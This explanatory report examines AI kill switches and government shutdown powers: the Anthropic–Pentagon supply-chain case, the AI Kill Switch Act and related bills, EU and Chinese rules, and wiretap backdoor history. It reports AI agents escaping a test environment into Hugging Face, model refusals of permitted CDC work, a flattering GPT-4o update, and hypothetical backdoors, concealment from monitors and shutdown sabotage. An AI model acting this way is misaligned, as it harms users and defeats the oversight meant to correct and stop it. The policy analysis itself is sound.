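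Approval also gives the Department time. Lin reasoned that a possible flaw in a future model was not an emergency, because the Department decides when to deploy that model and can keep using the version it has already tested. But if the Department's testers miss a harmful change, the Department will install it, and isolating the network will not prevent this.

### Withholding new versions

No technical arrangement can force a supplier to keep training new models for a customer. If Anthropic stopped, the copies already on the Department's network would keep running, but they would get no improvements or repairs.

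The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold, alter or condition access to critical technology creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. The institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, is right about withholding. An army that plans around one model depends on that model's supplier, whatever the supplier's motives. Hegseth's orders suggest that this dependence was strong. He called Anthropic a risk to national security but required it to keep providing services for up to six months, and the Department gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude.

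However, a supplier's open refusal to renew a contract is a familiar commercial problem, and the customer can plan for it by agreeing a notice period or keeping a second supplier ready. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another company. Newsday reports that OpenAI soon agreed to supply the military.

### Shaping behaviour before delivery

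Anthropic acknowledges that it can influence how its models behave in the Department's systems, but its brief quotes a declaration that it can do so "only prior to operational deployment". Isolating those systems cannot remove this influence, because it is already in the weights when the model is delivered.

Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so a user can lose the model's help at a bad moment without anyone at Anthropic acting at the time. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude refused some of its requests. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The Department uses Claude Gov, a separate set of models that Anthropic trained to handle classified material better.

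The two disputed restrictions were contract terms. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and no direct view of how the Department used the model. Claude's general training could still lead it to refuse a task the contract allowed. The Department should be able to find most of these refusals through ordinary testing, by giving the model the kinds of task it has planned and seeing which ones it won't do.

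The government's argument about poisoned updates is strongest for hidden behaviours, which are much harder to find. The Department's testers give each model prompts that imitate real uses, then compare its answers with people's answers and with baseline results for models. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that this testing would miss a vulnerability added by Anthropic. That was a good reason to reject the government's case, since the government was claiming the danger. But the tests could still miss a backdoor, because ordinary prompts rarely contain its trigger and black-box audits can miss a narrow secret loyalty.

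A hidden behaviour could also start during an operation without any message from the supplier, because circumstances alone can trigger it. Keeping the model static therefore prevents Anthropic from deciding to interfere halfway through a mission, but it does not rule out interference planned before delivery. The supplier would have much less control over planned interference, because it would have to guess the circumstances months ahead and, in Anthropic's case, could not see whether the behaviour had worked.

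There is no public evidence that Anthropic planted a backdoor. The Department said it was auditing the Anthropic technology it already had, and the government did not claim in court that the audit had found wrongdoing. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Any supplier could in principle hide a behaviour in a model, so the government had to show why Anthropic in particular might do it. It said it had lost trust in the company, citing Anthropic's public criticism and its questions about how the military used Claude.

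Anthropic answered that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Department's terms and then subverted its systems in secret. This argument is persuasive about Anthropic's motives. It also means that a customer can't treat a supplier's willingness to sign as evidence that a model is safe, so it should test every supplier's models equally carefully.

### Two courts, two results

Anthropic had to go to two courts because the two designations were based on different laws. On 26 March, Judge Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked one designation and the related orders. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in how the military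 obtains AI during a war.

Judge Lin of the Northern District of California gave a final ruling on 27 August, mostly in Anthropic's favour. Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public statements and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Lin also ruled that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this as covering hidden acts, not an open disagreement about contract terms. The ruling left the Department free to choose another supplier by ordinary means.

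The appeals court reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas upheld the designation under the other law, whose broader definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt its use.

In summarising the decision, Katsas relied not on a remote switch but on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. He also mentioned a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which had left the Department unsure that the model would perform as needed. Lin had given this dispute much less weight. It began with an Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the Department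 before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

The two rulings therefore differ less about the technology than about the law. Lin found that Anthropic could not reach a deployed model, while Katsas found enough risk in what the company does before delivery. Almost every commercial model is trained to refuse some requests, so the second ruling could affect many other suppliers. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling broadens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.

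On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing, and the case was still going on in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases is a small number to base a forecast on.

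### What the customer loses

A supplier that cannot reach a copy of its model cannot interfere with it, but also cannot stop or repair it in an emergency. If Anthropic discovered a backdoor in a Claude Gov model it had already delivered, it could not switch the model off or look through the Department's prompts to see whether anyone had used the trigger. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene. The company would have to warn the Department and its contractors, who would have to find and stop every copy themselves.

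This arrangement may suit an army. An unexpected shutdown during an operation could lead to deaths, and the Department has the staff to monitor its own systems and stop them. A hospital with a small IT team might be safer if the supplier could intervene. A supplier that serves 50 hospitals could notice a pattern of wrong doses long before any one of them did, provided it can see how the assistant is performing.

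The hospital could also let the supplier send warnings but allow only its own staff to stop the assistant. That would prevent the supplier from interrupting the service during a payment dispute. But the assistant would keep running until someone at the hospital read the warning and acted on it, even if the warning came at night. The repair would also take longer, because the hospital would have to test the new version before installing it. Skipping the tests could let in the kind of harmful update that the hospital's approval process was meant to stop.

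## Which laws and bills let a government order a shutdown?

In early December 2026, no US statute written for AI let a federal official order a company to stop a model, though several bills in Congress would create that power. The Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic in June. The European Union and China already let officials take some AI products off the market or suspend a service, but they wrote those rules mainly for unsafe products and unlawful content.

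A law that only requires a company to be able to stop its model leaves the company to decide when to stop it. Officials need a separate power to order a shutdown, but the company may have no quick way to carry out their order if the law doesn't also require it to have one.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Duty to be able to stop | Official power to order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | In force | None | Used this way once, on a disputed legal basis |
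| California's SB 53 | In force | None | None |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 | None specific to shutdown | The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Originally due in August 2026; Commission proposed a delay | A "stop" button or similar procedure | National authorities can require withdrawal or recall |
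| China's generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | For unlawful content | Authorities can suspend a service |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Yes | Yes, after certain incidents |
| California's November recommendations | No bill yet | Yes, with a demonstration | Yes, if the company refuses to act |

### Who and what the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, the bill expires and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, although Lieu will by then hold the fourth-highest post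 among the Democrats who run the House.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would put the Department of Homeland Security in charge, through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The bill would apply to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company would have to comply if it runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt.

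In the hospital example, the foundation model's developer would probably have to comply. The supplier almost certainly would not have to, because it earns far less than $500 million. An order to the developer could therefore stop the hospital's assistant even though the hospital has no contract with the developer.

The revenue test is ambiguous because it counts revenue from "such technology" in the previous year. If this means one particular model, a new model would be exempt until at least the following January, because it earned nothing the year before. On that reading, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have been exempt when the government acted against them in June 2026, three days after their release. If it means all of a company's expensive models, only a newcomer would be exempt. CISA could settle this, since the bill requires it to update both definitions within 90 days and then every year.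 The agency would have to consider the burden on small businesses, what the systems can do and how companies release their weights.

CISA's rules would require each company to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The agency would also have to consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", O'Brien and colleagues' term for their range of measures. These include slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, and moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Because CISA would only have to consider these measures, its final rules might require a shutdown procedure but not a rollback procedure.

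The duty fits hosted models best, because a company that hosts a model and also publishes its weights could stop its own service but not the downloaded copies. CISA might exempt those copies, or write rules so strict that companies stop releasing weights. A company that only publishes weights, and earns nothing from hosting, would probably fall outside the bill.

The duty, read literally, would also conflict with the Defense Department's use of Claude. Anthropic has sworn that it cannot remotely stop the copies on the Department's network, and the bill makes no exception for isolated government systems. Unless CISA let the Department take over the duty for those copies, Anthropic might have to build the remote shutdown switch that the Department had accused it of having.

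Supporters mostly defend the duty to have a kill switch. In the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argues that no existing law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the duty to brakes, which make it safe to drive fast, and expects developers that can stop their agents to win customers for riskier work.

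The same announcement cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. This is good evidence that voters support the requirement, but weaker evidence that they support giving the government power to order a shutdown, because someone can want OpenAI to have an off switch without wanting the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when to use it.

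### How much computing $100 million buys

The bill sets its threshold in dollars, so the amount of computing it represents depends on prices. As a rough estimate, suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, a common threshold in AI policy, would take:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

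At $2 per chip-hour, this costs about $139 million. On the same assumptions, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10²⁵ operations.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table estimates how many operations $100 million would buy at three prices, for the example chip and a faster one.

| Price per chip-hour | 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second | 10¹⁵ operations per second |
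|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
| $2 | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| $4 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 9.0 × 10²⁵ |

The highest figure is ten times the lowest. The Secretary would determine the market price, but the bill does not specify which date's price to use. If it is the price on the day of an incident, the law could stop covering a model as computing gets cheaper, even though the model is no less dangerous.

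The threshold may already be too high to cover some leading models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That is only an upper limit, so it doesn't show which models the bill would cover. On the $2 estimate, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would cost about $125 million and be covered, while one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ would cost about $69 million and not be covered.

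The bill's test refers to the computing power used to develop a system, though Broadband Breakfast describes it as the cost of training the system. "Developed" could cover failed runs, experiments and the production of training data, which might bring many more models over the threshold. Companies would have a strong incentive to leave these out, so CISA would need to define the term and have some way to check their figures.

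A cost threshold is still a reasonable starting point because it is easy to understand and spares small companies the expense of complying. But the danger comes from what a model can do rather than what its developer spent, and better training methods keep reducing the cost of a given ability. CISA could correct for this in its annual updates if it used its authority to consider capabilities.

### When the department could order a shutdown

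The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
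- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Opponents worry about this part of the bill. Charles (2026) warns in the subtitle of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* that the government could shut down AI technology "on a whim". That overstates the power, because the Secretary would have to identify an incident, choose a proportionate response and defend it in court. But the two officials consulted could not veto the order, and the definition of an incident is very broad.

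The loss-of-control clause sets no minimum level of harm. Its general definition requires only an unintended goal, and dangerous actions appear only as examples. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes the clause more narrowly, as covering a risky action that the developer did not intend. OpenAI's GPT-4o update that flattered users might have qualified, since the model was in effect pursuing their approval at the expense of good advice. The Secretary could not reasonably have ordered a full shutdown over that, but could perhaps have ordered a milder measure.

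Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that kill switch proposals leave it unclear who makes the decision, what gets shut off and when that is justified. Lieu's bill names the person who decides but is much vaguer about what the order could contain. The Secretary could order "action proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", and the bill lists stopping the model and suspending accounts only as examples. It does not clearly exclude an order to retrain a model or change its instructions, and an official who could demand that would have far more influence over users than one who could only switch the model off.

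In another respect the power is narrower than its supporters suggest, because the government can issue an order only after an incident has happened. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said that the power would let the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but in the text a credible risk matters only for the graduated measures that CISA must consider requiring. To justify an order, an official who expected a disaster the next day would have to argue that a loss of control had already begun.

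If someone activated a backdoor and the hospital's assistant began sending patients' records to a stranger, the assistant would be pursuing a goal its developer never intended, so the Secretary could act. If a researcher found the same backdoor before anyone had used it, the Secretary's power to act would be much less clear. The government might argue that the model was concealing an ability from monitors, but a model that has never received its trigger is not obviously concealing anything. The developer would then have to decide for itself whether to withdraw the model.

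None of the four incidents counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The exception makes sense because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and punishing them for finding it would encourage them to look less hard. But the exception could exclude both cases Lieu's office cites in support of the bill. Amazon's own researchers found the Fable jailbreak in June, and nobody has shown that an attacker used it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July during an internal evaluation, as Broadband Breakfast points out.

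The government would have a better argument in the July case. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs, so the break-in may not count as part of the test. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could have relied on that phrase. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident, which may be why the bill fits it so poorly. Congress could fix this by ending the exception when a system affects anyone outside the test.

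The department also has to find out that something has gone wrong. The bill would give a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI began stopping its agents eight days after they reached Hugging Face's systems, so in a similar incident, a company that took the full 15 days could report it too late for an order to help.

### Carrying out an order and appealing against it

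A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (recorded data about how the model ran). This would protect the evidence and let the company restore the model if the government later withdrew the order. The company would have to tell operators and users about the order as far as practicable, and confirm to the department that it had complied. CISA would then verify compliance by inspecting the site or the company's records.

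The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to keep the model off in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. Within 60 days of receiving the order, the company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The text doesn't require the company to wait for the Secretary's answer first.

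The bill's procedure is clearer than the one Anthropic had in June. Under the bill, the company would have had an answer within a week, whereas the export order lasted 18 days. But the bill sets no end date for an order and no standard for restoring a model, so an official could keep a model off by repeatedly refusing to restore it, until a court intervened. The appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, so a developer could not count on it to overrule the government quickly on security.

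Only the company could use these appeals. The hospital would learn that it had lost its assistant, but the bill gives it no right to ask the Secretary for an exemption while doctors arrange a replacement. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline. Information that companies submitted in confidence would be exempt from public-records laws. Customers might therefore never see the evidence behind a shutdown.

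A company could face a fine of up to $2 million a day for breaking the ordinary rules and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, including by defying an order. The department would first have to hold a hearing and consider the company's culpability and good faith. A minor breach that the company corrected within 30 days would not count as a violation.

The larger fine would be severe for the smallest companies the bill covers. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine would be almost 15 times its daily revenue. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay than to stop, at least for a while. To deal with this, the bill lets the Attorney General ask a court to enforce the law directly, because defying a court is much riskier than paying a daily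 fine.

### Other bills in Congress

Feldgoise and colleagues also list Senate bill S. 5417 and a bill from Representative Thomas Kean Jr. among recent proposals to require AI kill switches. They note that only some of the proposals they discuss would let officials order a shutdown, so a bill with "kill switch" in its name may only impose a duty on companies.

In September the Senate blocked another proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act. Its sponsor, Republican John Kennedy, had asked for unanimous consent, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single senator can stop a bill under that procedure, so the result doesn't show that most senators opposed it.

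On 19 November, Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would give the government emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. Officials could act before any harm occurred, which Lieu's bill mostly doesn't allow, but companies would have less warning of what might lead to an order. Bureau of AI objects that the phrase sets a standard of judgement without stating what evidence would meet it, so whoever held the power would have to interpret it under pressure. The sponsors could still address this in the full text.

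Another bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), could limit what states can require. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state duty to demonstrate a shutdown might survive this, but a faster deadline for reporting incidents probably would not. On 19 November one of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version that would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. A week later, Broadband Breakfast reported that the new text had not yet appeared. Lieu accepts that federal rules could replace state ones, but would reject a bill that stopped states from going further.

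### California's veto and its new proposals

In 2024, California nearly enacted SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a large model. The AI Kill Switch Act would take effect later in a model's development, since it applies to companies already selling access. SB 1047 would therefore have covered a model that caused trouble during training or internal tests, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

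SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. On the estimate above, a model just over the computing limit would cost $139 million, which also exceeds the cost limit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. The same objection applies to Lieu's threshold, and Kaplan's statement about the computing behind Claude strengthens it.

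Newsom also signed a law that had the state's emergency services office study AI threats to critical infrastructure (Governor of California, 2024). A year later he signed SB 53, which is now in force (Governor of California, 2025). It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, but it neither requires an off switch nor lets officials order a shutdown.

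After the incidents of summer 2026, Newsom issued an order on 18 September that required state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The order also sped up two new laws on independent auditors, but it did not itself give anyone the power to shut down a model. In it, Newsom asked a panel of four experts, among others, how companies and the state could stop dangerous models in time.

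California published the resulting recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

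This makes the state's power a last resort, which should reassure companies that respond responsibly. It could also cause arguments about what counts as a refusal, like the one between the White House and Anthropic over Fable. A California law would work better if it set a deadline after which a failure to act counted as a refusal.

Two of the recommendations would address weaknesses in Lieu's federal bill. The first would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut down a model. Lieu's bill requires them to have that capability but provides for checks mainly after an order. A drill would show how long a shutdown takes and which services fail as a result. The second would give companies 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days under current state law. Reports filed that quickly may contain mistakes, but officials can correct those much more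 easily than they can respond to a report they haven't received.

None of this is law yet. Legislators could propose new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority". A Californian order might affect people far outside the state, because the largest developers are based there and run the same models for customers everywhere. A company might be able to block only Californian users, but that would do little about an agent attacking computers in another state.

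### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general law on stopping AI systems. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to give human overseers, where appropriate, a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. This gives the organisation using the system the power to stop it. If the hospital were in the EU and its assistant counted as high-risk, the hospital's own staff would need a way to stop it.

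The words "in a safe state", which have no equivalent in the American bills, require the makers of a high-risk system to consider during design how it can stop safely, instead of leaving that to whoever presses the button. For example, an assistant that stops halfway through updating a patient's record may leave an old dose next to a new diagnosis.

The maker of a high-risk system must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it if they have reason to think it breaks the rules. National authorities can order the same if an evaluation finds that a system breaks the rules, and can restrict or withdraw it themselves if the maker does nothing. Withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers, while a recall can also disable it for existing ones.

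Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A system bought today may therefore not yet have the required stop button.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine therefore rises with a large company's turnover, while Lieu's bill sets a fixed daily maximum. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the Act's maximum is $1.5 billion, equal to 75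 days of fines at the maximum in Lieu's bill.

The EU's threshold is also much lower. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, which would cost about $14 million on the earlier estimate. Most of the Claude models that Kaplan described as using fewer than 10²⁶ operations could still exceed the EU's threshold. However, the EU's procedure relies on evaluations, requests for information and discussions with the company, so it is better suited to removing a persistently unsafe model than to stopping an agent within an hour.

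China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, let the authorities suspend a service offered to the public in mainland China if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. A provider that discovers unlawful content must stop generating or transmitting it, and must restrict or suspend users who break the law with the service.

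This power is broad, since Chinese rules on unlawful content cover political speech as well as fraud and violence. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it covers small chatbots as well as leading models. But the measures regulate services and their content, and they exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. They would probably not cover a breakout during an internal test, like OpenAI's, although other Chinese laws on computer crime and network security might.

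### Why the British government rejected a kill switch

Supporters of a kill switch in Britain wanted an amendment on shutting down data centres. In September 2026, the government rejected calls for such a switch. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) gives the main objection, that even with a switch, Britain would face systems "created in the US".

This is a good objection to a power that covers only data centres in Britain. If a British hospital uses a model that runs in Virginia, cutting off the electricity to a data centre near London does not affect the model and might only disconnect the hospital's other services. A dangerous agent could also attack British computers from abroad, and ministers would have to ask the American government or the developer to stop it.

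The argument is less persuasive against a duty on companies that sell to British customers. The EU can threaten a foreign company's sales and revenue even when the model runs outside Europe. Britain's threat would be weaker because its market is smaller, but Britain could still require developers to name someone who can stop the service and to help customers prepare for a shutdown.

A domestic power would also be useful for a system that did run in Britain, such as a copy of an open-weight model that someone was running in a rented data centre. The American developer could not stop that copy, and the US government could not directly order a British data centre to disconnect it.

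## Does a built-in override give attackers a new way in?

A built-in override gives attackers something new to steal. How much security the owner loses depends mainly on what the override can do and whether somebody already had that much control over the system. Security researchers have argued about this since the 1990s, when the US government began promoting built-in access to encrypted calls and requiring it in telephone networks. Their central point is that anyone who obtains the police's credentials can also use access built for the police. Critics often cite the Clipper chip, the Athens phone tapping and the Salt Typhoon intrusions together, but the three cases support different conclusions.

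### A flaw in the Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let investigators decrypt them. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, explains how it worked. Each chip had its own secret key, and two agencies each held a share of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing its serial number and an encrypted copy of the call's key. An investigator with a wiretap could read the serial number, ask both agencies for their shares, combine them and recover the call's key. To stop users from leaving out the block, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a valid one.

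Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found in 1994 that the receiving chip's check was weak because it relied on a 16-bit checksum (a number calculated from other data to reveal errors). Such a checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could soon find a false block that passed the check but was useless to an investigator.

This flaw let users keep the strong encryption while keeping the government from listening, but it did not let outsiders listen to anyone's calls. NIST (1994) replied that the government had still met its "basic design objective" of secure communications that allowed lawful wiretaps. That was true for users who didn't tamper with the device, but criminals had the most reason to tamper with it. Only AT&T ever made a full product with the system, which the government eventually abandoned.

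Clipper is therefore better evidence that an override can be unreliable than that it gives attackers a way in. An AI override could fail in the same way if a dishonest operator, or an agent with access to the shutdown software, found a way around it while officials still believed it worked.

### The Athens phone tapping

In Athens, unknown intruders used access built for the police to spy on people it was supposed to protect. From August 2004 to March 2005, they tapped about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone Greece's network, including those of the prime minister, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, and an employee of the US embassy. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the operation from parliamentary testimony and technical documents.

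Vodafone's switches, the computers that connect calls, came from the Swedish company Ericsson. In early 2003, a general upgrade installed software on them that could copy a call and send the copy to a police line. Ericsson also sold a management program in which staff entered each court order, so that an auditor could compare the orders with the taps that were running. Vodafone had not bought that program, so it lacked the usual means of controlling and checking taps.

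The intruders altered 29 blocks of the switches' software so that they could start taps directly. They stored the list of tapped numbers in memory that the switch did not report, and sent copies of the calls to their own mobile phones. Even if Vodafone had owned the management program, an audit might have missed these taps because the intruders kept them off the official list.

The intrusion came to light by accident. In January 2005 a switch recorded errors about undelivered text messages, Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate, and Ericsson found the rogue software in March. Vodafone removed the software immediately, which probably warned the intruders. It also lost important log files. Bellovin (2007), in *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal*, stresses the value of logs, including those kept for purposes other than security. Nobody had identified the culprits when Prevelakis and Spinellis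 wrote about the case.

The tapping function did not get the intruders into the network, and altering the switches took considerable skill and perhaps an insider. But once they could alter the switches, they did not have to build a system for copying calls, because Ericsson had already built one.

### What is established about Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state-backed hackers, broke into telephone companies around the world in a campaign that became public in October 2024. CISA and the FBI confirmed in a joint statement that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied "certain information that was subject to U.S. law enforcement requests" made under court orders. The group got into at least nine American providers and breached the lawful-intercept systems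 of several, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). Telephone companies use these systems to carry out court-approved wiretaps, which a mid-1990s US law called CALEA requires them to support.

It is less clear that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems. Susan Landau, a security researcher, says in *Cybersecurity Expert Warns of Government Vulnerabilities Following Salt Typhoon Attack* (2025) that the attack exploited weaknesses stemming directly from CALEA. But a senior FBI official quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) said these systems were not necessarily the hackers' first way in. At two of the companies, investigators found that the hackers had explored other parts of the network before moving to the CALEA equipment.

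The government had not disclosed the hackers' methods by January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025), and many of the breached systems did not keep proper logs. The networks also had serious weaknesses unrelated to wiretaps. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the government had been warned of a "perilous" situation four years earlier. On this limited evidence, CALEA made the break-ins more valuable to the hackers, but nobody has shown that it made them possible.

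An attacker can also go after the officials who hold the access. On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity on one of its networks, which holds data from electronic surveillance. Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that the intruders used the infrastructure of a commercial internet provider working for the bureau. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026), they probably obtained the phone numbers of people under surveillance. Those numbers would let a foreign government work out which of its agents the FBI was watching. The link to China was still only suspected in the spring of 2026.

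### The reasoning of "Keys Under Doormats"

The standard statement of the argument against such access is *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2015), a report by 15 computer scientists, including Blaze, Bellovin and Landau. They were responding to American and British officials who wanted access to encrypted messages and phones. They argued that nobody had described a way to provide this access without making everyone less secure, though they did not object to lawful surveillance as such. They gave three main reasons.

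Giving the police access to encrypted messages would undo a good security practice called forward secrecy. Modern messaging software deletes each encryption key soon after use, so a thief who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. If the police must be able to read those messages, someone has to keep a means of decrypting them, and a thief can steal it.

Built-in access would also make systems more complicated. Every new feature can interact with the others and create a flaw, and developers would have to add this feature to a vast number of products. Police normally use such access in secret, so outsiders would find it harder to test. The NSA once examined telephone switches built to comply with wiretapping rules and found security problems in every one submitted.

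Finally, the credentials would be a very attractive target, since whoever stole them would have the same access as the police. Engineers usually protect such keys by keeping them offline or splitting them among several people, but Abelson and colleagues thought that the police's demand for quick access would rule this out. Insiders are also a danger, and at Telecom Italia they appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006.

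Abelson and colleagues considered jurisdiction the greatest obstacle to government access. If the United States can demand access to a product, so can Britain and China, and the manufacturer has to decide which governments to obey.

### How far the argument applies to AI

The argument applies only partly to a hosted AI model, because it never had the protection that encryption gives. End-to-end encryption prevents even the company running a messaging service from reading the messages, whereas the host of an AI model can already stop the model, replace it and, in most cases, read what users send.

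A law that lets an official order the host to stop a model changes who makes the decision, but it doesn't have to create new technical access. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic's own staff carried out the Commerce Department's order, so someone who had broken into the department's computers could not have gained access to the models that way. They might have sent a forged letter, but Anthropic could have checked it with a phone call.

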